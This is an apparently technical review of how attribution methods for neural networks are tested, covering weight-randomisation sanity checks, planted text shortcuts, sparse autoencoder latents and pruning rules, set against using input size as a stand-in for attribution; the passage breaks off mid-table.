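When an input's size and its attribution score disagree in a traffic forecaster, either could be wrong, because nobody knows in advance which map cells the network relies on. Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling the network or the data. A good attribution map should change after they destroy what a network has learned, and it should highlight the right inputs when they construct the data so that those inputs are known.

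### Replacing learned weights with random ones

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues erased everything a network had learned, layer by layer, and recomputed the attribution map after each step. They gave the last layer new random weights, then the layer below it, and so on down to the input. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large image classifier. They also randomised each layer on its own, keeping the others intact.

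After each step they compared the new map with the original. One measure was Spearman's rank correlation, calculated with and without the signs of the scores. Maps of the plain gradient changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through each ReLU, hardly changed. On an X-ray of a child's bones, its maps for a trained network and a completely random one looked the same.

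With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the attribution maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's outline after several rounds of randomisation. The correlation without signs reflected this, but the correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

The pattern arises because both methods multiply by the input. New weights change the gradient but not the photograph, so pixels with large values still tend to get large scores. The sign of a score also depends on the gradient, so with random weights it is about equally likely to be positive or negative.

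In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images with shuffled labels. It memorised more than 95% of the labels but could only guess on new images. Its maps for gradient times input and integrated gradients had different signs from those of a properly trained network, but they still showed the digit so clearly that a viewer could easily have mistaken them for real explanations.

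### One image and two random vectors

Adebayo and colleagues then removed the network to isolate the effect of the input. They multiplied a photograph, pixel by pixel, by each of two unrelated random vectors and compared the products. The photograph dominated both products, even when the random vectors changed drastically. They concluded that methods close to gradient times input might mostly return the input when the gradients are noisy, as they often are.

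The formula for log scores shows how strong this effect should be. Let s_x be the spread of log size across the pixels and s_g the spread of the log magnitudes in each random vector. The two products share only the photograph, so the correlation between their log magnitudes is

s_x² / (s_x² + s_g²)

This is 0.5 if the spreads are equal and 0.9 if size varies three times as much as the random numbers.

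Images with many zeros are a more extreme case, because zero times any number is zero. Adebayo and colleagues found the effect particularly prominent for handwritten digits on a black background. Consider an idealised digit whose strokes all have the value 1 and whose background is 0. Multiply it by two unrelated random vectors whose entries are equally likely to be positive or negative. If q is the share of pixels that are zero, Spearman's correlation between the two products, ignoring signs, is

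3q / (1 + q + q²)

The background pixels tie for the lowest ranks in both products, and the white stroke pixels take the highest ranks in random order. The two products agree only because both rank the strokes above the background. The correlation between pixel size and either product, again ignoring signs, is the square root of the same expression.

| Share of pixels that are zero | Size and one product, ignoring signs | Two products, ignoring signs | Two products, with signs |
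|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0 |

When 80% of the pixels are zero, size has a rank correlation of 0.99 with scores made from random numbers. Yet all the white pixels have the same size. A 28 × 28 image would have about 157 of them, so choosing a pixel by size would give about a 1 in 157 chance of finding the one with the highest score. When the scores keep their signs, the correlation between the products disappears because the zeros move to the middle of the ranking, between the negative and positive scores.

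A fair test of size should therefore leave out inputs that are exactly zero, or report results for nonzero inputs separately. This matters for data such as word counts, where most entries are zero, but probably less for mobile traffic in a busy city, where few map cells would have no traffic.

### Criticism of the randomisation tests

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about* that the similarity between maps came from two choices in the analysis. Adebayo and colleagues had ignored signs and had included pixels that score zero under integrated gradients only because they equal the reference value. When Sundararajan and Taly corrected both, the scores from a trained network and a random one were uncorrelated. This is a good defence of integrated gradients, but it doesn't support using size as a substitute, because size has no sign.

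Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raise another objection, to the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a random network might respond to it too, and similar maps for the trained and random networks could both be correct. They designed tasks in which the right answers differ between networks. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both networks were 99% accurate. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original tests, highlighted the relevant object for each network, and these maps looked different from its maps for a random network.

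Yona and Greenfeld tested only guided backpropagation and the plain gradient, so their results don't show that gradient times input is reliable. But their design counts against using input size in place of an attribution score. The two networks receive the same image but depend on different parts of it, so ranking the pixels by the size of their values can't be right for both.

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, tried to repair gradient times input. They compute a map for every possible label and keep a pixel only if the chosen label gives it the highest positive score or the lowest negative one. With random gradients, every label is equally likely to give a pixel its highest or lowest score, so with 1,000 labels only one or two pixels in a thousand would remain, leaving the map nearly blank. In a trained network more pixels remain, because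 the scores for a label roughly add up to its output, and the chosen label usually has a much higher output than the others. The method compares labels, so it wouldn't work for a traffic forecaster with a single output.

The most thorough criticism of the randomisation test is by Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They showed that a map of pure noise gets an excellent result because two noise maps are never alike, which gives noisy methods an unfair advantage. The plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients all did better than guided backpropagation on the randomisation test, but worse when Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured the effect on the output.

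Many image networks have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its outputs stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map had to stay similar too.

Binder and colleagues also argue that large values tend to contribute most even when the weights are random. Suppose a unit with random weights receives values from equal numbers of strong and weak units, and the strong ones are at least ten times as active. When the strong units make a positive contribution, the chance that the weak ones together contribute more is at most about 3%, by the researchers' formula. The chance is higher if the weak units are more numerous, up to 25% if there are 100 of them for each strong one.

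When scores follow input size in a random network, they may be correct for that network, because its output depends mostly on the large values. The randomisation tests therefore show that size and score can match without any learning, but they don't prove that gradient times input is unfaithful.

Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether a map responds to the weights, not to rank methods that pass. Recent work is mostly consistent with this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the tests as necessary but not sufficient, and *Playing the network backward* leaves out the image-similarity measure that Binder and colleagues criticised.

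The choice of measure still matters. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a test of SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, on an image classifier with random weights in its last three layers. The rank correlation between the maps from before and after randomization was about 1.00, so by that measure the map barely changed. The image-similarity measure was only 0.45 to 0.56, which suggests that the map changed considerably.

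### Input magnitude as a control in a weather forecaster

Most randomisation tests compare one attribution map with another, so the reader has to infer how closely either follows the input. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores with the input directly. Its network forecasts the weather six hours ahead from two earlier states of the atmosphere. The input has about 4.8 million entries in 166 fields. Each field covers one variable, such as temperature at a certain height, at one time.

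They randomised all the weights at once, with five different sets of random numbers, and made four comparisons:

- the trained network's scores with a random network's scores
- the scores of two random networks
- the trained network's scores with the input
- a random network's scores with the input

They used Pearson's correlation for the maps because many scores were almost zero, and they feared that these would inflate Spearman's correlation, as the zeros do in the digit example.

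The random networks' maps resembled each other more than they resembled the trained network's maps, so training had changed the scores. This was true for both integrated gradients and gradient times input. The results were similar for 50 forecasts chosen at random and for the 50 with the largest errors.

Lucatelli and colleagues found almost no correlation between scores and inputs across individual entries. When they added up the absolute values within each field, the ranking of fields by score partly agreed with the ranking by magnitude. But when they removed one field at a time, the removed field's score predicted the change in the forecast better than its magnitude did.

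Distance probably explains much of the mismatch between magnitude and score for individual entries. A forecast for one place depends mainly on the weather nearby, so an extreme value on the other side of the world can have a large magnitude but a score near zero. In one temperature forecast during Hurricane Laura, the scores were concentrated around the target location, and the most relevant field was the same temperature variable six hours earlier. A rule based on location might have done well here without any scores, just as picking the central cell might in traffic forecasting.

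### Large gradients on an uninformative block

The gradient alone is another possible substitute for the attribution score, since size may fail because it leaves the gradient out. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* with a dataset they built called BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, called the null block, contains a square pattern of lines unrelated to the class. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

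The networks classified 99.99% of new images correctly. Setting the null block to zero left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks evidently relied on the digit. But the gradients were large in both blocks.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the null block had large gradients because the digit appears there in other images. A network has to detect a digit in either block, so it stays sensitive to both. To test this, they made a version of the data in which the digit is always at the top, and the large gradients on the null block disappeared. The large gradients also disappeared on the original images when the researchers used adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered slightly to make it misclassify them.

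The gradient is right about sensitivity here, because drawing part of a digit in the null block might well change the output. The gradient is misleading only if someone reads it as showing what led to the current prediction.

The right answer is also less certain than it looks. The network's raw output can change without changing its prediction, and the gradients describe the raw output. Shah and colleagues found that integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion, which covers part of an image and records the effect, also highlighted the null block. The raw output may therefore depend partly on that block, even if the prediction doesn't.

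Size would do no better on these images, since both blocks contain bright lines on a dark background. But it does much better on the simplified data that Shah and colleagues used for a mathematical proof. In the basic version, each example has ten inputs. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which gives the class, and the other nine are zero. The proof shows that a certain idealised network trained on such data can have equally large gradients for all of the first five inputs and none for the last five. Here is an example in which the third input carries the class:

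| Input | Size | Gradient | Gradient times input, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | c | c |
| 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 0 | c | 0 |
| 6 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient narrows the choice to five inputs, while size and gradient times input both identify the right one every time. Both would also identify it in a random network, as long as the network's gradient for that input wasn't zero, because the other nine inputs always score zero. Size succeeds because of how the researchers built the data. If they added an eleventh input that always equalled 1, like the pattern in the null block, size could no longer distinguish that input from the one that matters.

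### Shortcuts planted in text

Language models provide a different test, because word vectors are rarely zero. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted words that decide the label in three collections of texts. They used short film reviews from SST2, long film reviews from IMDB, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not.

The researchers used three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, a single made-up word determines the label. In the second, that word determines the label only if another made-up word is also present. In the third, the order of two made-up words determines the label. The researchers inserted the words into copies of real texts, set the labels accordingly, and added the copies to the original training data, which made it 20% larger.

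They then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test sets in which every text contained a shortcut, the models were at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained only on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing, so nothing else in the texts revealed the label.

The researchers tested an LSTM and BERT, an early transformer. Both represent each word as a vector, so the gradient for a word is also a vector. One score was the length of the gradient vector, which measures sensitivity. Another, gradient times input, multiplies the word's vector by its gradient entry by entry and adds the products. The table gives the share of top-scoring words that were planted, counting the top word for single-word shortcuts and the top two for the others.

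| Texts | Shortcut | LSTM, gradient length | LSTM, gradient times input | BERT, gradient length | BERT, gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | one word | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| SST2 | word in context | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SST2 | ordered pair | 0.51 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| IMDB | one word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| IMDB | word in context | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
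| IMDB | ordered pair | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity | one word | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Toxicity | word in context | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Toxicity | ordered pair | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

Averaged over the nine rows, gradient times input scores 0.82 on the LSTM, compared with 0.61 for gradient length. On BERT, gradient times input scores 0.44, compared with 0.98 for gradient length. Including the input as a factor therefore helped on the LSTM and hurt on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy, but they didn't test this.

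A score near 0.5 for a two-word shortcut often means that the method found one of the words and missed the other. For the word-in-context shortcut in the Wikipedia comments, someone ranking words by gradient length would have had to read down to about the 26th word on average to find both on the LSTM, while the top two were usually enough on BERT.

The accuracy checks are less conclusive for these two-word shortcuts. Every text in the test sets contained both words, so a model that ignored the context word could still have been perfectly accurate. The researchers discouraged this by adding one of the two words to some ordinary training texts without changing their labels. BERT's gradients also picked out both words, which suggests BERT used both. But some of the LSTM's low scores could reflect what the model had learned rather than a failure of the attribution method. All the results come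 from one training run per model.

The choice of reference value also made a large difference on BERT. Integrated gradients with a reference of all zeros scored the same as gradient times input, to two decimal places. When the reference was instead the vector for BERT's mask token, which stands for a hidden word, the score for single-word shortcuts rose from 0.29 to 0.71 on SST2 and from 0.59 to 0.99 on IMDB. A vector of zeros apparently doesn't represent a missing word well. The length of a word's vector, which is its distance from zero, may therefore be a poor measure of how much the word adds.

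Bastings and colleagues didn't rank words by the length of their vectors. Their results for gradient times input don't show how such a ranking would do, because that score is the product of three things: the length of the word's vector, the length of the gradient, and the cosine of the angle between them. The method's poor results on BERT could come from the angle rather than the length of the word's vector. A test of the ranking would also need to make sure that the planted words had vectors of ordinary length. The researchers added these words to the vocabulary specially, so their vectors could be unusually long or short for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

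## Large activations and large effects inside language models

The value of each unit in a network, called its activation, is an input to later layers. Concluding that a language model relied on its largest activations to answer a question therefore treats the size of an input as its attribution score. Bastings and colleagues did not rank words by size, but other researchers have tested size as a stand-in for attribution using activations deeper inside language models.

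### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so its activation is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the activations as a combination of many more features, called latents. Ideally, each latent represents one concept. If z is the list of activations at one token, the autoencoder computes

h = σ(z W_enc) and ẑ = h W_dec

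The function σ sets most entries of h to zero, and ẑ is an approximate copy of z. Each latent adds its own row of W_dec to ẑ, scaled by its activation.

People usually name a latent after the texts that activate it most strongly. To steer a model towards a topic, they strengthen a latent whose name matches that topic. This assumes that a latent that activates strongly on a text also strongly affects what the model writes next.

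A latent's size is partly arbitrary. If we doubled its vector and halved its activation, the copy ẑ would stay the same, but the latent would rank lower by size. Comparing latents by size therefore makes sense only if their vectors have the same length.

### Removing the strongest latents

*Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared activation size with GradSAE, a method that uses activation times gradient, which is gradient times input applied to latents. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, answered questions about short passages. The researchers kept only the questions it answered correctly, so its accuracy before any change was 100%.

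They used an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents at layer 9. They ranked the latents by each rule, averaging over all the tokens in the prompt. Then they set the highest-ranked latents to zero and had the model answer again. The table gives the percentage of answers that still matched exactly.

| Latents removed | Chosen by size | Chosen by activation times gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
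| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| half (about 51) | 53.4% | 30.6% |

"Half" means half the number of latents active on the last token, which was about 103 on average.

The strongest latents clearly matter, since removing 51 of them spoiled nearly half the answers. But size is a much less efficient way to find the important ones than activation times gradient. Removing one latent chosen by activation times gradient did more damage than removing 20 chosen by size, and removing ten did more damage than removing the 51.

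The two top halves had only 18% of their latents in common, and the two bottom halves only 0.3%. If both rankings had covered the same 103 latents, these two overlaps would have been about equal. The rankings must therefore cover a larger pool, presumably every latent active anywhere in the prompt. An overlap of 18% could then be well above chance, although with the same 103 latents it would have been worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

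Removing the lowest-ranked latents had almost no effect under either rule, with accuracy staying at about 98%. This fits the earlier result that a small enough input can't have a high score. But the test is easy to pass if most of the latents in the pool are unimportant. Shu and colleagues didn't remove latents at random for comparison, which would have shown how easy the test is.

Size did worse in later layers. Removing the top half by size left accuracy at 73.8% at layer 20 and 69.5% at layer 31, compared with 9.1% and 6.5% for activation times gradient. This is likely because the size rule averages over the whole prompt. Late in the network, few layers remain to carry information from the passage to the position where the model writes its answer, so strong activations on most of the passage no longer matter much.

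The pattern was similar in Meta's Llama 3 8B. Removing the latent ranked first by size left 88.6% of answers correct, while removing the one ranked first by activation times gradient left 65.7% correct.

Each passage came with several questions, so the researchers could check whether the top latents changed with the question. When latents were ranked by size, 90% of the top half stayed the same from one question to another, compared with 50% when they were ranked by activation times gradient. This helps explain why size misses so much. The strongest latents mostly reflect the passage, which makes up most of the prompt, but the answer depends on the question.

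### Whether zeroing is a fair test

Activation size did much worse than attribution scores, even though the test zeroed latents, which should favour size. Zeroing removes a latent's whole activation, while adding a fixed amount to it would test only the gradient.

But activation times gradient has an even greater advantage, because it estimates the effect that the test measures. Like gradient times input, it is a straight-line approximation of how much the output changes as the value goes from zero to its present level, and Shu and colleagues justify their method this way. So it was always likely to win. It could still have lost if the model's response was strongly curved, or if removing many latents together had a very different effect from the sum of removing each one separately.

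The experiment is still useful because it measures how much is lost by leaving out the gradient. The researchers didn't rank latents by the gradient alone, so we can't tell how much is lost by leaving out the activation. They also tested only one measure of size, the average over the prompt. Averaging gives a low rank to a latent that responds strongly to a single decisive word, so ranking by the maximum might have worked better.

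A second experiment is less closely tied to the formula. The researchers removed the top latents for one question and inserted the top latents for another question about the same passage, to see whether the model would answer the other question instead. With ten latents, this worked only 8.0% of the time when the latents were chosen by activation times gradient, and only 4.6% when they were chosen by size. Size was at a disadvantage because its top latents were nearly the same for both questions, so the swap changed little.

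### A large latent with almost no effect

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from the same model, Gemma 2 9B. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. The researchers ranked latents with FDFI, a statistical method for finding latents whose activations vary with the output, and then zeroed two of these latents, one at a time.

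| | Latent ranked 1st by FDFI | Latent ranked 23rd by FDFI |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the activation removed | 97 | 24 |
| Probability of "Turkish" afterwards | 0.353 | 0.403 |
| Change predicted from the gradient | 0.012 | 0.224 |
| Actual change | 0.015 | 0.201 |

Size here combines the latent's activations at every token except the first. The last two rows are in standard deviations of the log-probability. The first latent was four times as large, but removing it had less than a tenth of the effect, so its effect per unit of activation was about 50 times smaller.

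Removing either latent made the correct answer, "Turkish", more likely, so both had been lowering its probability. The size of their activations has no sign, so it couldn't have shown the direction of this effect.

On a similar prompt about Lebanon, the two latents were close in size (18.6 and 15.3). Zeroing the larger one left the probability of "Arabic" at 0.448, and zeroing the other raised it to 0.462. These illustrative prompts are not a fair sample, because the researchers picked them after seeing their overall results, using a rule that accepted only tasks where gradient-based selection had beaten FDFI.

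### Why observed activations don't determine the effect

Guo and colleagues also prove that activations and outputs recorded on ordinary prompts generally don't determine what an intervention will do. Here is a small example of the problem. Suppose a model has two latents, a and b, and we have recorded two prompts:

| Prompt | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 9 |

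The output could be 2a + 3 or 2a + 10b − 17, since both formulas fit both prompts exactly. Zeroing b on either prompt has no effect under the first formula but lowers the output by 20 under the second. We can't determine which formula is right from any statistic computed from the table, because b never varied.

In general, if an intervention moves the activations, on average, in a direction in which the recorded prompts never differed, and we know little else about the network, the recordings are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. This situation is common because activations have far more dimensions than a typical experiment has prompts. In the researchers' own tests, which compared at most 11 prompts at a time, nearly all of a typical steering change pointed in such a direction.

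The proof applies to raw size too, since size is computed from recorded activations alone. It shows that the recordings aren't enough to guarantee that size is right, not that size is usually wrong. Anyone with the model's weights can get the missing information from the gradient.

### Probes, correlations and the sign of an effect

Guo and colleagues then tested predictions on four models, using tasks such as recalling facts and doing simple arithmetic. They zeroed one latent at a time and checked whether two methods had predicted the direction of the change in the output. The methods were activation times gradient and a probe, which was a straight line fitted to a latent's activation and the output across prompts.

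| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe did worse than chance, partly because of how its predictions were scored. It reads only the last token, so it predicts no change when a latent is inactive there, and the researchers counted that as a miss. In another analysis, they fitted probes to averages over the whole prompt, which removed nearly all predictions of no change. These probes agreed with the sign of the gradient-based score in 46% to 84% of cases. On the two Gemma models, they agreed in about half of cases, little better than guessing.

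None of these experiments tested raw size. They compared the gradient with correlations, rank tests, differences between class averages, probes and FDFI, all of which measure how a latent varies with the output rather than how large it is. A latent that is equally large on every prompt has no correlation with anything, but removing it could still ruin the answer.

One result suggests that size is useful. Researchers used gradients, correlation, a rank test and probes to choose sets of up to ten latents, then zeroed each set on new prompts. The sets chosen with gradients had larger effects than the others in all 28 combinations of model and task. The probes' sets had the smallest activations, which partly explains their weaker effects. But the gradient-based sets also had larger effects per unit of activation removed, so size explains only part of the gap.

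The gradient also became less reliable as the changes to the latents grew. In 28 combinations, the researchers checked whether it could identify the latent with the strongest steering effect among those FDFI had selected. It succeeded in all 28 when they changed the latents by one standard deviation. It succeeded in 16 when the change was as large as the latent's highest recorded activation, and in only 5 when the change was five times that, compared with about 3 expected from guessing.

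### Latents that respond and latents that drive

A latent can respond strongly to the input but have little effect on the output, because these are separate functions. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured both in Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

For each latent, the researchers first computed the 20 tokens that its vector promotes most when passed directly to the model's final layer. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest activations that occur on one of these tokens. For the output score, they strengthened the latent after the neutral opening "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the model was to continue with one of the 20 tokens.

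One latent at layer 8 responds to the word "primary". It has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When the researchers strengthened it a lot, the model repeated "school" instead of writing about primary things, as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent at layer 22 that promotes the word "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Strengthening it by the right amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

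Few latents had high scores of both kinds. Latents in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third tended to have high output scores. Many latents named after the texts that activate them will therefore describe the model's input but have little direct influence on its output.

Steering improved when Arad and colleagues discarded latents with low output scores. They report a two- to threefold gain on a standard benchmark over another team's published results. In their own comparison, the filter raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 (an 86% gain) and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31 (21%). Simply asking the model to write about the topic scored about 1.07.

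*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that the latents whose activations best matched a behaviour weren't the best ones for steering it. But neither study ranked latents by raw size. A high input score means a latent responds to predictable words, not that its activation is large. Steering also adds activation instead of removing it, so these results are about sensitivity. A latent that is poor for steering could still contribute a lot to the current answer.

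### Where activation size helps

Pruning shrinks a model by setting some of its weights to zero. The oldest rule removes the smallest weights, regardless of the activations they multiply. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, improved on this rule by also accounting for activation size.

Suppose a unit adds up two inputs of 50 and 1, with weights of 0.1 and 0.5. The products are 5 and 0.5. Removing the smaller weight would change the total by 5, while removing the larger one would change it by only 0.5. The researchers' rule, called Wanda, therefore gives the weight from input j to unit i the score

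|Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared activations of input j over a sample of text. Within each unit, Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores.

In language models with more than about 6 billion parameters, a few activations are around 100 times larger than typical ones. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which zeroing these activations badly damaged the model. Because size varies much more than the other factor here, the formula for log scores predicts that size should be a good stand-in for the attribution score.

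LLaMA 7B averaged 54.2% accuracy on seven tasks after Wanda removed half its weights, and 46.9% when half were removed by weight size alone, compared with 60.0% for the full model. The 65-billion-parameter version averaged 66.7% after pruning with Wanda, almost the same as the full model's 67.0%.

Wanda uses the gradient as well as size, though. For a single unit, the gradient of its total with respect to an input is the weight on that input, so Wanda's score is gradient times input without the sign. The score leaves out only how much the unit's total affects the model's final output. Wanda compares only weights that feed the same unit, and on any one token that factor is the same for all of them, so leaving it out doesn't change their order.

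This is probably not the whole explanation. Sun and colleagues found that comparing weights within each unit also helped when they used weight size alone, but didn't help in image classifiers.

### Wanda against attribution scores

If Wanda already includes most of what matters, a full attribution score should add little. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* by removing half the weights feeding each unit. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

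| Rule | Llama 2 7B, perplexity | Llama 2 7B, accuracy | Llama 3 8B, perplexity | Llama 3 8B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 5.48 | 59.7% | 6.13 | 63.9% |
| Weight size | 16.13 | 51.3% | 206.82 | 38.8% |
| Wanda | 6.94 | 55.9% | 9.86 | 57.1% |
| LRP | 7.14 | 54.7% | 9.82 | 55.2% |

Wanda was slightly better than LRP overall, and it needs no backward pass. LRP did better only when the scores were computed from more sample text.

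LRP did better at a narrower job, finding the few weights that a small model needs to work out who receives something in a sentence. The model could do this task with fewer weights when LRP selected them than when Wanda did, and neuron activation alone did worse than both. Wanda worked best when Hatefi and colleagues compared weights within each unit, and LRP when they compared weights across the whole model. We would expect this if the factor missing from Wanda cancels within a unit but not between units.

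In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured effects more directly. They switched off each attention head (a part of the model that moves information between tokens) and recorded how much worse the model did on reasoning problems. They then multiplied each weight's size by a factor from 1 to 10, depending on the importance of its head.

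The results against Wanda are mixed. With 20% of the weights removed from Llama 3 8B, the new method scored 70.8% on science questions, compared with 43.9% for Wanda, but Wanda led on mathematics problems by 72.1% to 65.4%. The two were nearly tied on Mistral 7B with 20% removed. With half the weights removed from Llama 3 8B, the new method's perplexity rose to 428, compared with 56 for Wanda. Some of the differences may be noise. Wanda's mathematics score was 59.5% with 10% of the weights removed and 72.1% with 20% removed, although removing more weights should normally do more harm.

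### When size fails at the bottom of the ranking

Activation size does far worse without the weights. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) ranked units across all of Llama 3.1 8B and removed the lowest-ranked 30%.

| Ranking | Perplexity after removing the lowest 30% |
|---|---|
| Average activation | 139,874 |
| Row version of Wanda | 360,083 |
| LRP | 830 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 |
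| LRP and integrated gradients combined | 66 |

Ranking by average activation left the model predicting worse than one that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability, which would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Even the best result is poor, since models of this kind normally have a perplexity below 10.

This can be consistent with the finding that size is reliable at the bottom of the ranking, because that finding applies only to inputs too small for any plausible gradient to make them important. 30% of all units is a large share. The ranking also compares units across layers, where typical activations and gradients can differ greatly. A unit may be small compared with those in other layers but important within its own.

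A control experiment suggests that the comparison between layers is a large part of the problem. Eswar and colleagues removed as many units from each layer as LRP had, but chose them at random within the layer. The perplexity was 459, far below the result for average activation and even below LRP's own 830. The same control for integrated gradients gave 1,301, compared with 98 for the units that integrated gradients had chosen. So integrated gradients identified dispensable units within layers, while LRP's advantage over size came from how many units it removed from each layer.

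The poor result for Wanda doesn't count against the original rule, because it comes from the row version. That version adds up the scores of all the weights feeding a unit and compares the totals across the model, so the missing factor no longer cancels.

Average activation also produced nearly the same ranking with 8 text samples as with 128, with a rank correlation of 0.99. LRP had the least stable ranking, at 0.91. Judging the methods by stability would therefore have favored average activation over LRP, even though average activation did far more damage.

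Attribution scores can also mislead pruning when they are computed for the wrong output. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. It reports that pruning neurons by their effect on the final answer token ruined the models' reasoning while barely changing their perplexity. Scores for single neurons were also unreliable, because individual effects cancelled out in groups smaller than about 100.

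## What a mismatch says about faithfulness

If the attribution scores for a network look nothing like the sizes of its inputs, we can conclude that the network relies on something other than large inputs only if the scores are faithful. Testing whether they are faithful requires changing the inputs and observing the output, and the result depends heavily on how the inputs are changed.

### Three readings of a mismatch

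The network may rely on small inputs. In the three-input model with sizes of 10, 5 and 1, the contributions were 1, 2 and 6, so correct scores had to rank the inputs in the opposite order to their sizes.

The attribution may also be wrong. Suppose the weights were all 0.5, so that the true contributions were 5, 2.5 and 0.5, but a faulty method still returned 1, 2 and 6. Size would give the right ranking, but the mismatch between size and attribution would be the same.

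The mismatch may also look larger than it is because of how it is measured. A KL divergence can be high because of one nearly empty cell, even if size and score rank all the inputs identically.

More than one of these can be true. In the traffic forecasters, a few nearly empty cells could account for the high KL values, and LRP, SHAP, LIME and volume all predicted under-provision no better than chance. The mismatch between LRP and volume therefore doesn't show which of them was closer to the truth.

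Random scores would produce a mismatch too. If a method ignored the network and assigned scores of 1, 2 and 6 at random, it would reverse the size ranking one time in six. With many inputs, random scores have an average rank correlation of zero with size. Faithful scores would also have a correlation near zero if the gradients varied much more than the inputs. Comparing the mismatch with a shuffled baseline can't distinguish these two cases, because the faithful scores would look shuffled as well.

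A match doesn't prove faithfulness either, since a map can copy the input without depending on the model. Checking that the scores have the right total doesn't help much. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out, methods whose scores always add up to the change in output pass this check trivially. Input sizes rescaled to the same total would pass it too.

### How a removal test works

A removal test compares a ranking with the network's behaviour. The most common version, called deletion, has five steps:

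1. Rank the inputs by score.
2. Replace the top input with a value that represents its absence, such as zero.
3. Run the network again and record the output.
4. Replace the next input as well, and continue until none of the original inputs is left.
5. Average the recorded outputs.

If the ranking is good, the output falls early and the average is low. The three-input model starts with an output of 9, and replacing its inputs with zero gives these results:

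| Ranking | After one input | After two | After three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By contribution | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Random (average of all orders) | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3.0 |
| By size | 8 | 6 | 0 | 4.7 |

Size does worse than random here because it ranks the inputs backwards. Without the random baseline, the test would have shown that size was worse than contribution, but not that it was worse than guessing.

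The reverse test, insertion, starts with every input replaced and restores the originals in order of importance. If the ranking is good, the output recovers early.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a network to produce attribution maps that do well on the insertion test. Their maps also did well on other checks, including a weight-randomisation test. But a good insertion result is weaker evidence of faithfulness when the method was trained to achieve it.

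### The replacement value

In a linear model, replacing input xᵢ with rᵢ changes the output by wᵢ(rᵢ − xᵢ). The test therefore rewards a ranking for finding inputs that are far from their replacements, as well as inputs with large weights. Here is a made-up forecaster with three masts:

| Mast | Traffic now | Usual traffic | Weight | Effect of replacing with zero | Effect of replacing with usual traffic | Effect of adding 1 |
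|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 98 | 0.5 | 50 | 1 | 0.5 |
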